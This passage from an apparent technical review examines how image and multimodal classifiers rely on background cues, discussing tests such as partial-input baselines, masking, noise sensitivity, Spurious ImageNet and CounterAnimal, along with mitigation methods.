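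They also tested models on reading comprehension, which requires answering a question about a passage or recognising that the passage contains no answer. Partial-input baselines beat majority-class accuracy by 32 to 71 percentage points on this task, compared with 20 to 30 on MNLI. Yet the models trained on complete examples changed their answers more than 95% of the time, so they relied less on the cues even though the cues were stronger.

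The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) says that above-chance baselines suggest models learn to exploit the cues. Given these results, that inference is unreliable where the cues are strong. A weak baseline was more informative. When it gained less than 10 points over majority-class accuracy, nearly all the models responded to the swapped text. However, a model could score well on the swap test just by checking whether two texts share words, because random pairs rarely do.

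One of the ten datasets, VQA 2.0, consists of questions about photographs. The model BLIP changed 89.6% of its answers when Elazar and colleagues swapped the question, but only 65.1% when they swapped the photograph. They describe the models as more attentive to images than to text, although by their own measure BLIP was more attentive to text on this dataset. Part of the difference is harmless, because the old answer is sometimes still right for the new photograph. This was true of four of the 25 swapped photographs that were checked, so even a perfect model would not change every answer.

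Partial-input baselines are still used for newer benchmarks. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a language model on a visual benchmark's questions without the images, then testing it on held-out questions. This training raised a model's accuracy by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench. It helped little on MMMU, but GPT-4o could already answer 52.3% of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the images. MMMU depends heavily on factual knowledge, so a model may not need to exploit quirks of the dataset to answer questions without seeing the images.

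### When every fragment looks clean

A failed fragment test can also mislead. Suppose the left and right borders of a picture can each be bright or dark, and the four combinations are equally common.

| Left border | Right border | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | Boat |
| Dark | Dark | Boat |
| Bright | Dark | Car |
| Dark | Bright | Car |

Half the pictures with a bright left border show boats, and so do half of those with a dark left border. The same is true of the right border. A classifier that uses only one border can't beat 50% accuracy, but one that compares both borders gets 100% without using the object.

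Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made a language dataset with the same property. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. When the premise contained A, the label was entailment if the hypothesis contained B, neutral if it contained D, and contradiction if it contained F. The other code words worked similarly, so the two code words together always determined the label, but neither did alone.

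They then looked for such cues in the real SNLI. Their classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. It scored 74.6% when they added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, so it solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version got wrong.

Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the extra noun seems useless to a person, but one of their own examples makes that doubtful. Given the noun "camera" and the hypothesis that a young boy is crying, the classifier correctly chose contradiction. People usually smile for cameras, so a person who had to guess might choose the same answer, just as they might guess "boat" from a patch of water.

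Photographs could easily contain cues that a classifier can find only by comparing two regions. Suppose a lens darkens the corners of all the boat pictures by 10 brightness levels, but exposure also varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 40 levels. The best rule based on a corner's brightness alone is right only about 55% of the time. Exposure doesn't affect the difference in brightness between the corner and the area next to it. If that difference otherwise has a standard deviation of only 2.5 levels, a rule based on it is right about 98% of the time. A low score on corner crops therefore rules out strong cues within the corner, at least for that classifier, but doesn't rule them out in the whole picture.

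### Networks that have never seen a hole

Experiments that test a network on crops seem to address the right question, but the network can fail on crops and masked pictures simply because they are unfamiliar. It may also start to favour particular classes on such images.

Jain, Salman and colleagues measured this effect on 10,000 ImageNet pictures in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They blacked out more and more 16-by-16-pixel squares and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. With half of each picture missing, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. These are understandable labels for a pattern of black squares, but they have little to do with the rest of the picture.

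Jain and colleagues call this distortion "missingness bias". The network's answers changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the answers were largely unrelated to the original ones. Filling the squares with other colours or random noise gave similar results. Blurring them, or using much larger squares, reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

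The bias can distort the results of a background test in either direction. A network that called every masked picture "carton" would score 100% on cartons and zero on everything else, but neither figure would measure how much it uses the background of an intact picture. If the most common class is the network's default answer, the overall score can be high, as it was on DeepWeeds.

Vision transformers partly avoid this problem because they label each patch of a picture with its position, so researchers can leave patches out instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of partly hidden pictures that transformers classified correctly but ResNet-50 did not.

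The fragment test could use the same technique by giving a transformer only the patches from one corner, which would avoid enlarging the crop into a blur. The input would still be unusual, since a picture is normally split into 196 patches. The result also would not apply to convolutional networks, which can't skip part of a picture.

Another option is to correct the network's answers. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), a linear adjustment to the class scores was enough to reduce the bias. According to the paper, this may not work for every kind of model, and other biases can remain.

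### Retraining without the missing pixels

A more common solution is to train a new network on pictures with the same kind of gaps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how much difference this makes by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour.

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on complete pictures | 76.68% |
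| Trained on complete pictures, tested with 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| Trained and tested with 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

Accuracy fell by 76 points without retraining but by only 13 with it, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar input rather than from a lack of information about the object.

Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset in which each example has sixteen numbers, but only four contain information about the class. All sixteen share a source of random noise, so a model trained on all of them can use the other twelve to cancel the noise in the useful four. When the researchers removed the twelve without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't drop until they began to remove the useful numbers.

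With photographs, a network might similarly use the brightness of a wall to estimate the lighting, and therefore how pale the object in front of it really is. Covering the wall would then lower accuracy, even if walls of that brightness were equally common behind every class. So a model can depend on the background without using it as a clue to the class.

When researchers retrain a network, they are no longer testing the one they wanted to know about, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Srikanth and Rudinger compare a model trained on partial inputs to a person who learns a task from examples with the important part missing. The person has to rely on giveaways, but might have learned the task properly from complete examples.

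How researchers choose which pixels to remove also affects accuracy after retraining. Hooker and colleagues designed their method to compare maps of the pixels that matter most to a network. Removing the pixels marked by a better map should cause a larger drop in accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered such maps without using the network or the data, so the changes could not add information about how the network decides. The maps often scored better anyway, and blurrier maps tended to score higher. One likely reason is that blurry maps lead to the removal of whole areas, while scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that a new network can use to infer what is missing.

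Replacing the background, like swapping the premise in the language experiments, avoids some of these problems because the model stays the same and still receives a complete picture. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) takes another approach with ImageNet classifiers, finding real photographs that contain the suspected cue but not the object. If a classifier confidently predicts the missing object, the cue alone is enough to produce that answer.

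### Is it wrong to use the background?

If such a test shows that a model uses the background, that is not necessarily a fault, because people use it too. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed people photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name a marked object. People named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest when everything outside the object's box was hidden. Showing the whole scene multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest. Moderately blurred surroundings helped about as much as sharp ones.

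Misleading surroundings also make people worse at recognition. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) reports that people made more mistakes when objects broke the ordinary rules of a scene, for instance by floating in the air or having the wrong relative size. A network's mistakes on mismatched backgrounds therefore don't alone show that it works differently from a person.

The human evidence has limits. Markov and Võ (2025, *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*) note that later researchers criticised the early experiments, which used line drawings, and had trouble replicating them. Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021, *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*) found that people named objects more accurately on a fitting scene, such as perfume in a bathroom, but that the benefit was only marginal on close-ups of a fitting material, such as bathroom tiles. A small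 crop is more like a close-up than a whole scene, so it's doubtful that people get much help from the kind of cue that fragment tests detect.

Using context is also sound reasoning when the world is stable. If the appearance of the object $o$ and the background $b$ are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{boat}\mid o,b)}{P(\text{car}\mid o,b)}=\frac{P(\text{boat})}{P(\text{car})}\times\frac{P(o\mid\text{boat})}{P(o\mid\text{car})}\times\frac{P(b\mid\text{boat})}{P(b\mid\text{car})}.$$

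In the benchmark with equal numbers of boats and cars, water is four times as common behind a boat as behind a car. If a blurry shape alone is twice as likely to be a boat as a car, water behind it raises the odds of a boat to 8 to 1. But if the shape is clear enough to favour "boat" by 1,000 to 1, a road behind it only reduces the odds to 250 to 1. Context, used well, therefore matters most when the object is hard to see, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and seldom changes the answer when the object is clear.

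The calculation depends on the factor of four staying correct. In a town where most boats sit on trailers, a model that still applies it will mistake a blurry boat on a road for a car. One response is to ignore any cue whose meaning might change. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues that this wastes information, and that a model should instead learn the cue's new meaning in each place. It can do this without new labels by using its own judgements of the objects as provisional ones. If it recognises enough boats by their hulls, it can learn that boats in this town tend to be on roads. The proof that this works requires the object and background to be independent within each class in the new place. An ordinary classifier does not make this adjustment.

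People who object to background cues can accept all this and still criticise the benchmark if it is meant to measure object recognition. Both models recognise exactly the same objects, but one scored 92% because it used the background when it did not recognise the object, while the other guessed and scored 80%. The extra 12 points could reflect a real advantage in a harbour, but they would be misleading for boats on trailers.

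Researchers disagree partly because they use "spurious" in different ways. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 defined the term by the absence of a causal link, as statisticians do. More common criteria were whether a correlation holds on new data (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), could cause harm (80), or is one that a person would use (53). Some papers used several criteria.

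Water passes some of these tests as a cue for boats. The association holds in many places, and people use it, but water isn't part of a boat. Bell and Wang question whether that makes it irrelevant, since a photograph of an angler holding a tench is about more than the fish, even if ImageNet gives it only one label. They also point out that a correlation can be useful without being causal. For example, the brightness of the night helps predict the tides because both depend on the moon.

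Relying on acquisition artefacts is much harder to defend than relying on context. The warmth of the sensor may identify a toy animal in one laboratory's pictures, but that cue is lost when somebody photographs the toy elsewhere with a different camera. People don't use such cues to recognise animals either. The argument for context therefore supports some use of the surroundings in ImageNet-9, but not the use of blank corners in NEC Animals.

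No experiment can decide what a benchmark ought to measure, but some results should matter both to those who defend a model's use of context and to those who criticise it. Defenders should count it as a failure if the background cue stops working in independently collected photographs, or if a misleading background changes the model's answer for a large, clear object. Critics should count it in the model's favour if it recognises clear objects on almost any background and its gains from context carry over to new collections. Even when blank corners reveal the class, a particular model may not be using them, and showing that it does requires changing the corners and finding that its answers change as a result.

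## How can a trained model be tested for its use of the object?

To test whether a trained model uses the object, researchers can add noise to the object, remove it, shrink it or move it. They can also look for photographs that show the usual background without the object.

### Adding noise

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) compares the effects of noise on the object and noise on the background. The researchers built a dataset, RIVAL10, from about 26,000 pictures in 20 ImageNet classes, which they merged into ten, such as bird, ship and truck. They hired workers to trace the objects in the pictures, so that random noise could be added to only the object or only the background. They used seven strengths of noise and repeated each test ten times.

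Their measure is relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). If $a_{bg}$ is a model's accuracy when the background is noisy, $a_{fg}$ its accuracy when the object is noisy, and $\bar a$ the average of the two, then

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

Suppose a model scores 90% with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects. The gap is 30 percentage points and the average is 75%. Since neither accuracy can exceed 100%, two accuracies that average 75% can differ by at most 50 points. The RFS is therefore 30/50, or 0.6. A negative RFS means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

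Dividing by the largest possible gap allows a fair comparison between models that tolerate noise differently. It also makes the measure unstable when a model makes very few mistakes. Accuracies of 99.5% and 98.5% differ by one percentage point but give an RFS of 0.5.

All the models scored above 90% on unaltered RIVAL10 pictures, and on average they were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. The lowest RFS came from ResNets with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. For the ship and bird classes, however, noise on the background often hurt performance more than noise on the object, and the pictures that best explained this showed water around the ships and branches around the birds.

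A background usually has more pixels than the object, so the same noise per pixel adds more total noise to the background. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with equal total noise and got similar results. A harder problem is that noise in the background can lower accuracy even if the background is no clue to the class. The network may use the background to estimate the lighting, as in the example of the wall behind an object, or the noise may disturb filters that cover the object's edge.

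*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) tests which cues a model relies on by adding noise to one suspected cue at a time. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 46 percentage points on the class "space bar" when noise covered the keys, and by 42 points on "band aid" when noise covered the fingers.

### Removing the object

Some ImageNet objects nearly always appear in the same surroundings. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) selected 15 such classes for *Hard ImageNet*, including ski, snorkel, hockey puck, balance beam and space bar. They had found that, for each class, the five internal features that contributed most to an adversarially trained ResNet-50's score all responded to something other than the object.

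Workers traced each object, and the researchers then removed it by filling its outline with grey, filling its whole bounding box with grey, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of background. The table shows the accuracy of two networks after the researchers replaced their last layers and trained the new ones to choose among the 15 classes. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. DeiT is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

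| Network | Whole pictures | Grey outline | Grey box | Covered with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (small) | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |

The fifteen classes are easy to tell apart by their settings, such as an ice rink or a ski slope. But the original DeiT, which chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, also named the missing object in more than half the pictures, whichever method the researchers used to remove it. The model did so several times less often on RIVAL10's pictures.

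Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models are not really learning to detect these objects. The removal test alone can't establish that, because a model that recognises skis perfectly could still guess "ski" from a snowy slope once the skis are gone. Their noise test is more relevant, and RFS was negative in many cases. But most of these objects are small, so equal noise per pixel puts more total noise on the background, which makes a negative RFS more likely. When total noise was equal and its strength was low, the retrained networks had a similar RFS on Hard ImageNet and RIVAL10.

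Part of the problem is how researchers prepare ImageNet pictures. They usually shrink each picture and keep only a square from the centre, and in Hard ImageNet this sometimes cuts the object out completely. A model can then get the right answer only from the surroundings, and doing so raises its benchmark score.

### Shrinking and moving the object

Objects in Hard ImageNet are smaller and further from the centre than those in RIVAL10, which might explain why the background matters more there. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested this by changing size and position while keeping the objects the same. They cut out the contents of each object's bounding box and used an inpainting program to fill the hole with plausible scenery. They then resized the object to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and pasted it into a background 224 pixels wide, in either the centre or the top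 right corner.

The background was either the object's own or one from another class. Fatima and colleagues call the result Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy among 1,000 classes for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Base, which scored 80.2% and 85.9% on the original pictures.

| Network | Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, own background | Corner, other background |
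|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 45.8% | 11.8% | 36.7% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 62.2% | 23.4% | 56.8% | 24.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 25% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 70.2% | 55.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 6% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |

Squeezing an object into a small square removes detail and distorts its shape, so the fall from 80.2% to 45.8% is a poor measure of the background's effect. That effect is the difference in accuracy between pictures with the same object at the same size but different backgrounds. For ResNet-50 and a central object, the difference was 17 percentage points when the object filled a quarter of the picture, 39 points at 14% and 34 points at 6%. For ConvNeXt-Base, it rose from 12 to 24 to 39 points as the object shrank.

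Fatima and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. Their evidence is strong for size but mixed for position, and they tested only one corner. With the smallest objects, changing the background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 34 points in the centre and 30 in the corner. But it divided accuracy by 3.9 in the centre and by 5.4 in the corner, so position seems to increase reliance on the background only when the drop is measured as a ratio.

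*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) also indicates how much size and position matter. With the right zoom and crop for each picture, the networks in that study could classify 98.91% of ImageNet pictures correctly. This figure is an upper limit, because searching over many crops gives many chances to find one that works, and a real user wouldn't know which to choose.

### Finding photographs without the object

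Neuhaus and colleagues worked with real photographs instead of edited ones in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers from its second-to-last layer. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training pictures of a class differ most, to rewrite the score for class $k$ and picture $x$ as

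$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant},$$

where $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$. For "hummingbird", one component responded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of that class's training pictures.

A researcher inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours. For each component, the researcher saw the training pictures with the largest contributions and a synthetic image generated to maximise that component. The researcher selected the components that responded to something other than the object, and 322 of them, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked the selection.

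The next step was to rank nine million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, by the strength of each component and look for images without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They even labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 components and named the set Spurious ImageNet. They score a classifier by AUC, the area under the curve. For hummingbirds, this is the chance that the classifier assigns a higher probability to "hummingbird" for a random ImageNet test picture of a hummingbird than for a random photograph of the cue alone. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that can't distinguish the two groups scores 0.5.

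| Network | Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC | Mean AUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | The full ImageNet collection, then 1,000 classes | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
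| ViT-B | The full ImageNet collection, then 1,000 classes | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

Training on the full collection of about 21,000 classes helped considerably. One likely reason is that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes there, so the network learns that they are not hummingbirds, flagpoles or koalas.

SpuFix corrects a trained network without retraining it, by subtracting the contribution of each suspicious component whenever that contribution is positive. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 0.6 points of ImageNet accuracy, and the other networks in the table lost at most 0.1. Some of the lost answers had been right for the wrong reason, such as "puck" for a crop without a puck.

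These photographs don't show how often a cue triggers a wrong answer in ordinary use, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only those that at least two of their four classifiers misclassified.

The method also depends on a person seeing what a component responds to. People can spot feeders and graffiti, but nobody would spot a faint difference in sensor noise, so the method is unlikely to find the kind of cue that classifiers used in the blank corners of NEC Animals. *SpurLens* (2025) has since used the same 100 classes to test models that take both images and text.

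### Heat maps

Heat maps, also called attribution maps, are popular because researchers can make one from a single picture without editing it. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, uses a late layer of the network, in which each filter $k$ has a map $A^k$ of where in the picture it responds. The method calculates how much a small increase in each filter's response would raise the class score, and averages this over all positions to get a weight $w_k$. The heat map $M$ is the weighted sum of the filters' maps, with negative values set to zero:

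$$M=\max\!\left(0,\sum_k w_kA^k\right).$$

Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, turned the map into a number by calculating the share of its total that falls inside the object's box:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{box}}M_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{picture}}M_i}.$$

The researchers tested a ResNet-50 on nine kinds of object. The share of importance that fell inside the object's box was 74% for camels but only 28% for snowboards, where the map was brightest on the sky. Yet the network classified 82% of the snowboards correctly and only 23% of the camels, so a high share does not guarantee that a network recognises the object. A low share may only mean that the object is small. If importance were spread evenly over the picture, the share would equal the box's share of the area, so small objects tend to score low, and the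 researchers did not correct for this.

In a second experiment, Szandała and Maciejewski applied the measure to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a VGG-11 and a program that drew the boxes automatically. The share for "seashore" was 2.5%, but only because a seashore has no object to put a box around. The share for the black and gold garden spider was 11%, and its heat maps highlighted the web. They then pasted a deer's head onto a spider's web, and the network labelled the picture as the spider. This confirmed that the web was a cue, as the heat maps had suggested, though a single picture is only an illustration.

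A heat map can highlight the object even when the model also relies on the background, because by a late layer each position combines information from a large part of the picture. For example, a filter might respond at the position of a boat only if there is water around it. The map will then highlight the boat, but replacing the water with a car park will switch the filter off and may change the answer.

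A map also shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. If a network identifies taxis by their yellow paint, its map will cover the taxi, but the map could also be centred on the taxi if the network relies on camera noise in those pixels.

RIVAL10 provides evidence that these problems occur in practice. Moayeri and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the traced objects and found similar overlap for models whose RFS differed widely. Overlap was lower on Hard ImageNet. This is consistent with models relying more on surroundings there, but coarse maps also overlap less with small objects, whatever the model relies on.

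A more recent method for vision transformers removes the patches of a picture one at a time and checks which ones affect the model's answer. Using it, Ozbulak (2025) found that some ImageNet classes contain cues outside the object that models easily detect, and published a list of the affected pictures. Removing a patch measures the actual change in the model's output, whereas Grad-CAM estimates it from the gradient. The method can still miss a cue that several patches share, such as the keys in a photograph of a keyboard, because removing one key leaves dozens of others.

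### Training models to rely less on the background

Researchers have also tried to change what models use, for example by damaging the background during training so that it becomes a less reliable clue. To do this, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, produced more than a million rough masks of objects and spurious cues in ImageNet pictures. Their method adds noise outside the object in a random half of the training pictures and penalises the model if its answers are sensitive to pixels in that area.

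Another approach, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of pictures with and without the cue. The *Hard ImageNet* study tried both methods and their combination, changing only the last layer each time.

| Network | Training | Whole pictures | Grey box over the object | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (small) | Ordinary | 96.8% | 80.5% | −0.19 |
| DeiT (small) | Noise outside the object | 96.4% | 78.7% | 0.02 |
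| DeiT (small) | Balanced pictures | 96.7% | 77.0% | −0.20 |
| DeiT (small) | Both | 96.5% | 77.0% | −0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 94.3% | 69.4% | −0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | Noise outside the object | 92.9% | 69.1% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | Balanced pictures | 94.4% | 67.5% | −0.27 |
| ResNet-50 | Both | 91.3% | 63.6% | −0.23 |

If a method works, accuracy with the object hidden should fall and RFS should rise. The results in Moayeri and colleagues' table are less favourable than their claim that the two methods improve every measure. Training with noise mainly improved RFS, which is itself a test with noise. Balanced pictures lowered accuracy with the object hidden by two or three points but made ResNet-50's RFS worse, so whether a method seems to work can depend on the test. Most of these changes are also small given that, with 750 test pictures, a single accuracy near 70% has a standard error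 of about 1.7 points.

A third approach is to separate what a model learns about an object from what it learns about the object's usual context. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020) reports that this improves recognition away from the usual context without lowering overall performance. A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), gives both sets of results for one version of the method. Across 16 pairs of animal attributes, average precision on pictures showing an attribute without its usual companion rose from 21.0 to 22.6 in the original but fell from 21.1 to 20.8 in the replication. Two pairs accounted for all of the original's average gain, and the replication found no improvement for either.

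Mixing backgrounds addresses the problem more directly. On ImageNet-9, training with random backgrounds removed the background gap but lowered accuracy on the original pictures by 13 points. Standard ways of altering training pictures don't have the same benefit. Fatima and colleagues compared a plain ResNet-50 with one whose training included erasing random areas and blending pictures together. The second scored higher on ordinary ImageNet pictures (80.3% against 76.1%), but lower when the object filled a quarter of the picture and was placed in the corner of another class's background (36.4% against 46.6%).

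### Small and off-centre objects

Fatima and colleagues also tested whether methods for reducing reliance on spurious cues still help when the object is small or off-centre. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 400 altered pictures per class. In 320 of these, the object had its own background and filled at least 14% of the picture. The other 80 covered the remaining combinations. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with deep feature reweighting and with Just Train Twice, which trains a model, repeats the examples it got wrong, and trains again.

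The "hard" pictures in the table have another class's background and an object that fills 6% or 14% of the frame. The "easy" ones have their own background and an object that fills 14% or 25%. The rest are "medium". All three groups include objects in central and corner positions.

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
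| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |

Nearly all the improvement on hard pictures came from including some in the training set. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, deep feature reweighting scored about two points higher on the hard pictures and about two points lower on the easy ones, while Just Train Twice scored lower on all three groups of pictures. When the training set had equal numbers of pictures of every combination, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 62.2% on the hard pictures, more than either special method achieved with the unbalanced set.

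Some of this gain may come from learning which backgrounds go with which objects, rather than from recognising objects better. The paper's description suggests that each object class always gets its new backgrounds from the same other class. If teapots always appear on ski slopes, a model can learn that a ski slope means either skis or a teapot, and choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000. Testing the fine-tuned models on new pairings would show how much of the gain comes from this.

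Other studies find limits to the special methods. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) found that existing methods were not very effective on four animal classes from ImageNet with two spurious correlations. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out that methods such as deep feature reweighting need labels for the cue, which datasets often lack, and that several cues at once split the data into groups too small to learn from. They propose generating altered pictures instead, with help from a human annotator.

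Models can score much higher on simpler tests. In Waterbirds, a standard test, models have to tell water birds from land birds in images of birds pasted onto land or water. Kuhn (2025) cites a vision transformer that scored 89.3% on the hardest combination of bird and background. In Fatima and colleagues' tests, a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 7.2% on small central objects with another class's background. The two scores aren't comparable, because that task has 1,000 classes instead of two, but a good result on Waterbirds doesn't show that a model can find small objects in misleading surroundings.

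### A combined protocol

A practical check can combine three tests on the same collection, with equal numbers of test pictures from each class.

1. Train a separate classifier on small crops from outside the objects' boxes, and compare its accuracy with chance.
2. Measure the trained model's background gap (the fall in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds), separately for large and small objects.
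3. Remove the object, fill the hole with background, and compare the trained model's accuracy with chance. As a control, cover an equally large piece of background in the original pictures, to see how much the editing itself disturbs the model.

The number of answers that change in the background exchange shows how reliable the result is. Suppose that, out of 1,000 objects, a random background turns 80 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{80+30}/1000$, or one point, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

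| Crop classifier | Fall after exchanging backgrounds | Accuracy with the object removed | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Small | Near chance | The dataset has cues outside the object, but there is no sign that the model uses them |
| Above chance | Small | Above chance | The model can use the background when the object is missing, but the object usually decides the answer |
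| Above chance | Large | Above chance | The model uses the background, and a misleading one can outweigh the object |
| Near chance | Large | Above chance | The model uses scenery that a small crop doesn't show |
| Near chance | Small | Near chance | These tests give no sign that the model relies on the background |
| Either | Large | Near chance | The background affects how the model processes the object, or the pictures without objects are too unfamiliar to classify |

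If the crop classifier succeeds on blank corners, the trained model should be tested by swapping only the corners between pictures of different classes, because swapping whole backgrounds also changes the scenery.

None of these tests removes traces of the camera from the object's own pixels, so a model could pass all of them and still depend on how the pictures were taken. Checking for that requires new photographs of the same kinds of object, taken by other people with other cameras, as in ObjectNet.

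## Do models trained on web images and text rely on the same cues?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned from images labelled with a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and their captions. One of its networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training adjusts both until an image's numbers resemble those of its own caption more than those of other captions. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and chooses the closest. Multimodal chat models combine an image encoder, often taken from a CLIP-style model, with a language model. The encoder turns each patch of the image into numbers, which the language model processes along with the words of a question to write an answer.

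Models trained on web images and text can also learn to rely on backgrounds, because a caption doesn't mark the part of the picture it describes. If most pictures captioned "polar bear" contain snow, snow helps to match the picture with the caption. Web collections are far larger than ImageNet and show objects in more places, which might weaken such shortcuts.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

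Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested this with a photograph collection called CounterAnimal. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife, and discarded any in which the animal was hard to see. They sorted the backgrounds by hand into 14 categories, such as snow, grass and water. For each animal, they found the backgrounds on which one CLIP model was most and least accurate, and kept the animal if the two accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 "easy" photographs and 5,926 "hard" ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

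The table compares networks trained on web images with captions to networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers that divide each image into square patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. All the networks classified images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The last column comes from a second version of the collection, for which Wang and colleagues used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead of CLIP to choose the backgrounds.

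| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Drop, backgrounds chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Web captions (the model that chose the backgrounds) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | Web captions (OpenAI) | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Web captions (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 17.1 |
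| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-101 | Web captions (OpenAI) | 64.3% | 45.2% | 19.1 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.8% | 68.2% | 13.6 | 22.9 |

The project web page for *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* describes ImageNet models as more robust than CLIP. The last column of the table makes that claim hard to defend in general. It shows that when backgrounds were selected for an ImageNet network's errors, the ImageNet networks in the table lost slightly more accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP models of the same design. Each kind of model does worse on backgrounds selected for the errors of its own kind, so neither version of the test compares them fairly.

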